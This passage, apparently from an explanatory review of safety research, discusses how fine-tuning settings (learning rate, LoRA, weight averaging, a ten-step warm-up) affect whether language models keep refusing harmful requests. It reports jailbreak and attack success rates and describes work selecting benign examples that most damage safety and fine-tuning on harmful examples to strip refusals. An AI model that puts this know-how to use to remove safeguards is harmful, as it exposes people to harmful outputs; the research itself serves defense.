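On Dolly, the better settings also slightly improved the model's general answers. The effect on refusals was even larger for Qwen2.5 3B, whose rate of complying with harmful requests fell from 63.5% to 13.3%. It still complied with 66.7% of jailbreaks, down from 83.1%.

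The last column is for a method that needs no safety data. It keeps a running average of the weights during training:

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Kim and colleagues say this keeps the model close to its original, safe weights, but the formula doesn't support that explanation. After *T* steps, the original weights are only η^*T* of the average. With η = 0.25, one of the values they tested, that is less than one millionth after ten steps. The measured improvement may be real, but either it has some other cause or the method differs from the printed formula.

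Other experiments also suggest that the size of the training steps matters. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) studies harmless examples that its method selects as especially damaging to safety. The damage increased with the learning rate, then leveled off. It was greatest with 50 to 100 selected examples and declined with more, probably because the examples selected later were less damaging and diluted the earlier ones.

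### The first ten steps

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that an even simpler change, a *warm-up*, protects refusals. The learning rate starts near zero and rises to its normal value, in this case over ten steps. The warm-up reduced the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, and from 15.4% to 3.3% after fine-tuning on database queries.

The constrained loss in their main experiments included the same warm-up. Without the warm-up, the rate after fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries was 23.1%, about the same as with no defense, so nearly all of the protection on that dataset came from the warm-up.

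A ten-step warm-up removes the equivalent of about five steps at the full learning rate. The runs on summaries and queries lasted more than 600 steps, so the warm-up reduced total training by less than 1%. So small a change could matter because the damage came early. Without a warm-up, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten steps of training on the summaries, close to its level at the end of training.

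Qi, Panda and colleagues think the cause is again the opening of the reply. An aligned chat model gives a very high probability to starting a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The fine-tuning examples usually start with the answer itself, so the first few tokens produce large gradients. The large early training steps then disturb how the model begins all its replies, including refusals.

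These results suggest that accidental loss of safety behavior is largely avoidable. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data may need few or no safety examples if it uses LoRA, a lower learning rate and a warm-up.

Gentler training settings don't help preserve safety behavior when the data trains the model to comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 89.4% with a warm-up and 88.9% without one. LoRA didn't prevent deliberate removal of safety behavior in Lee and colleagues' experiments either.
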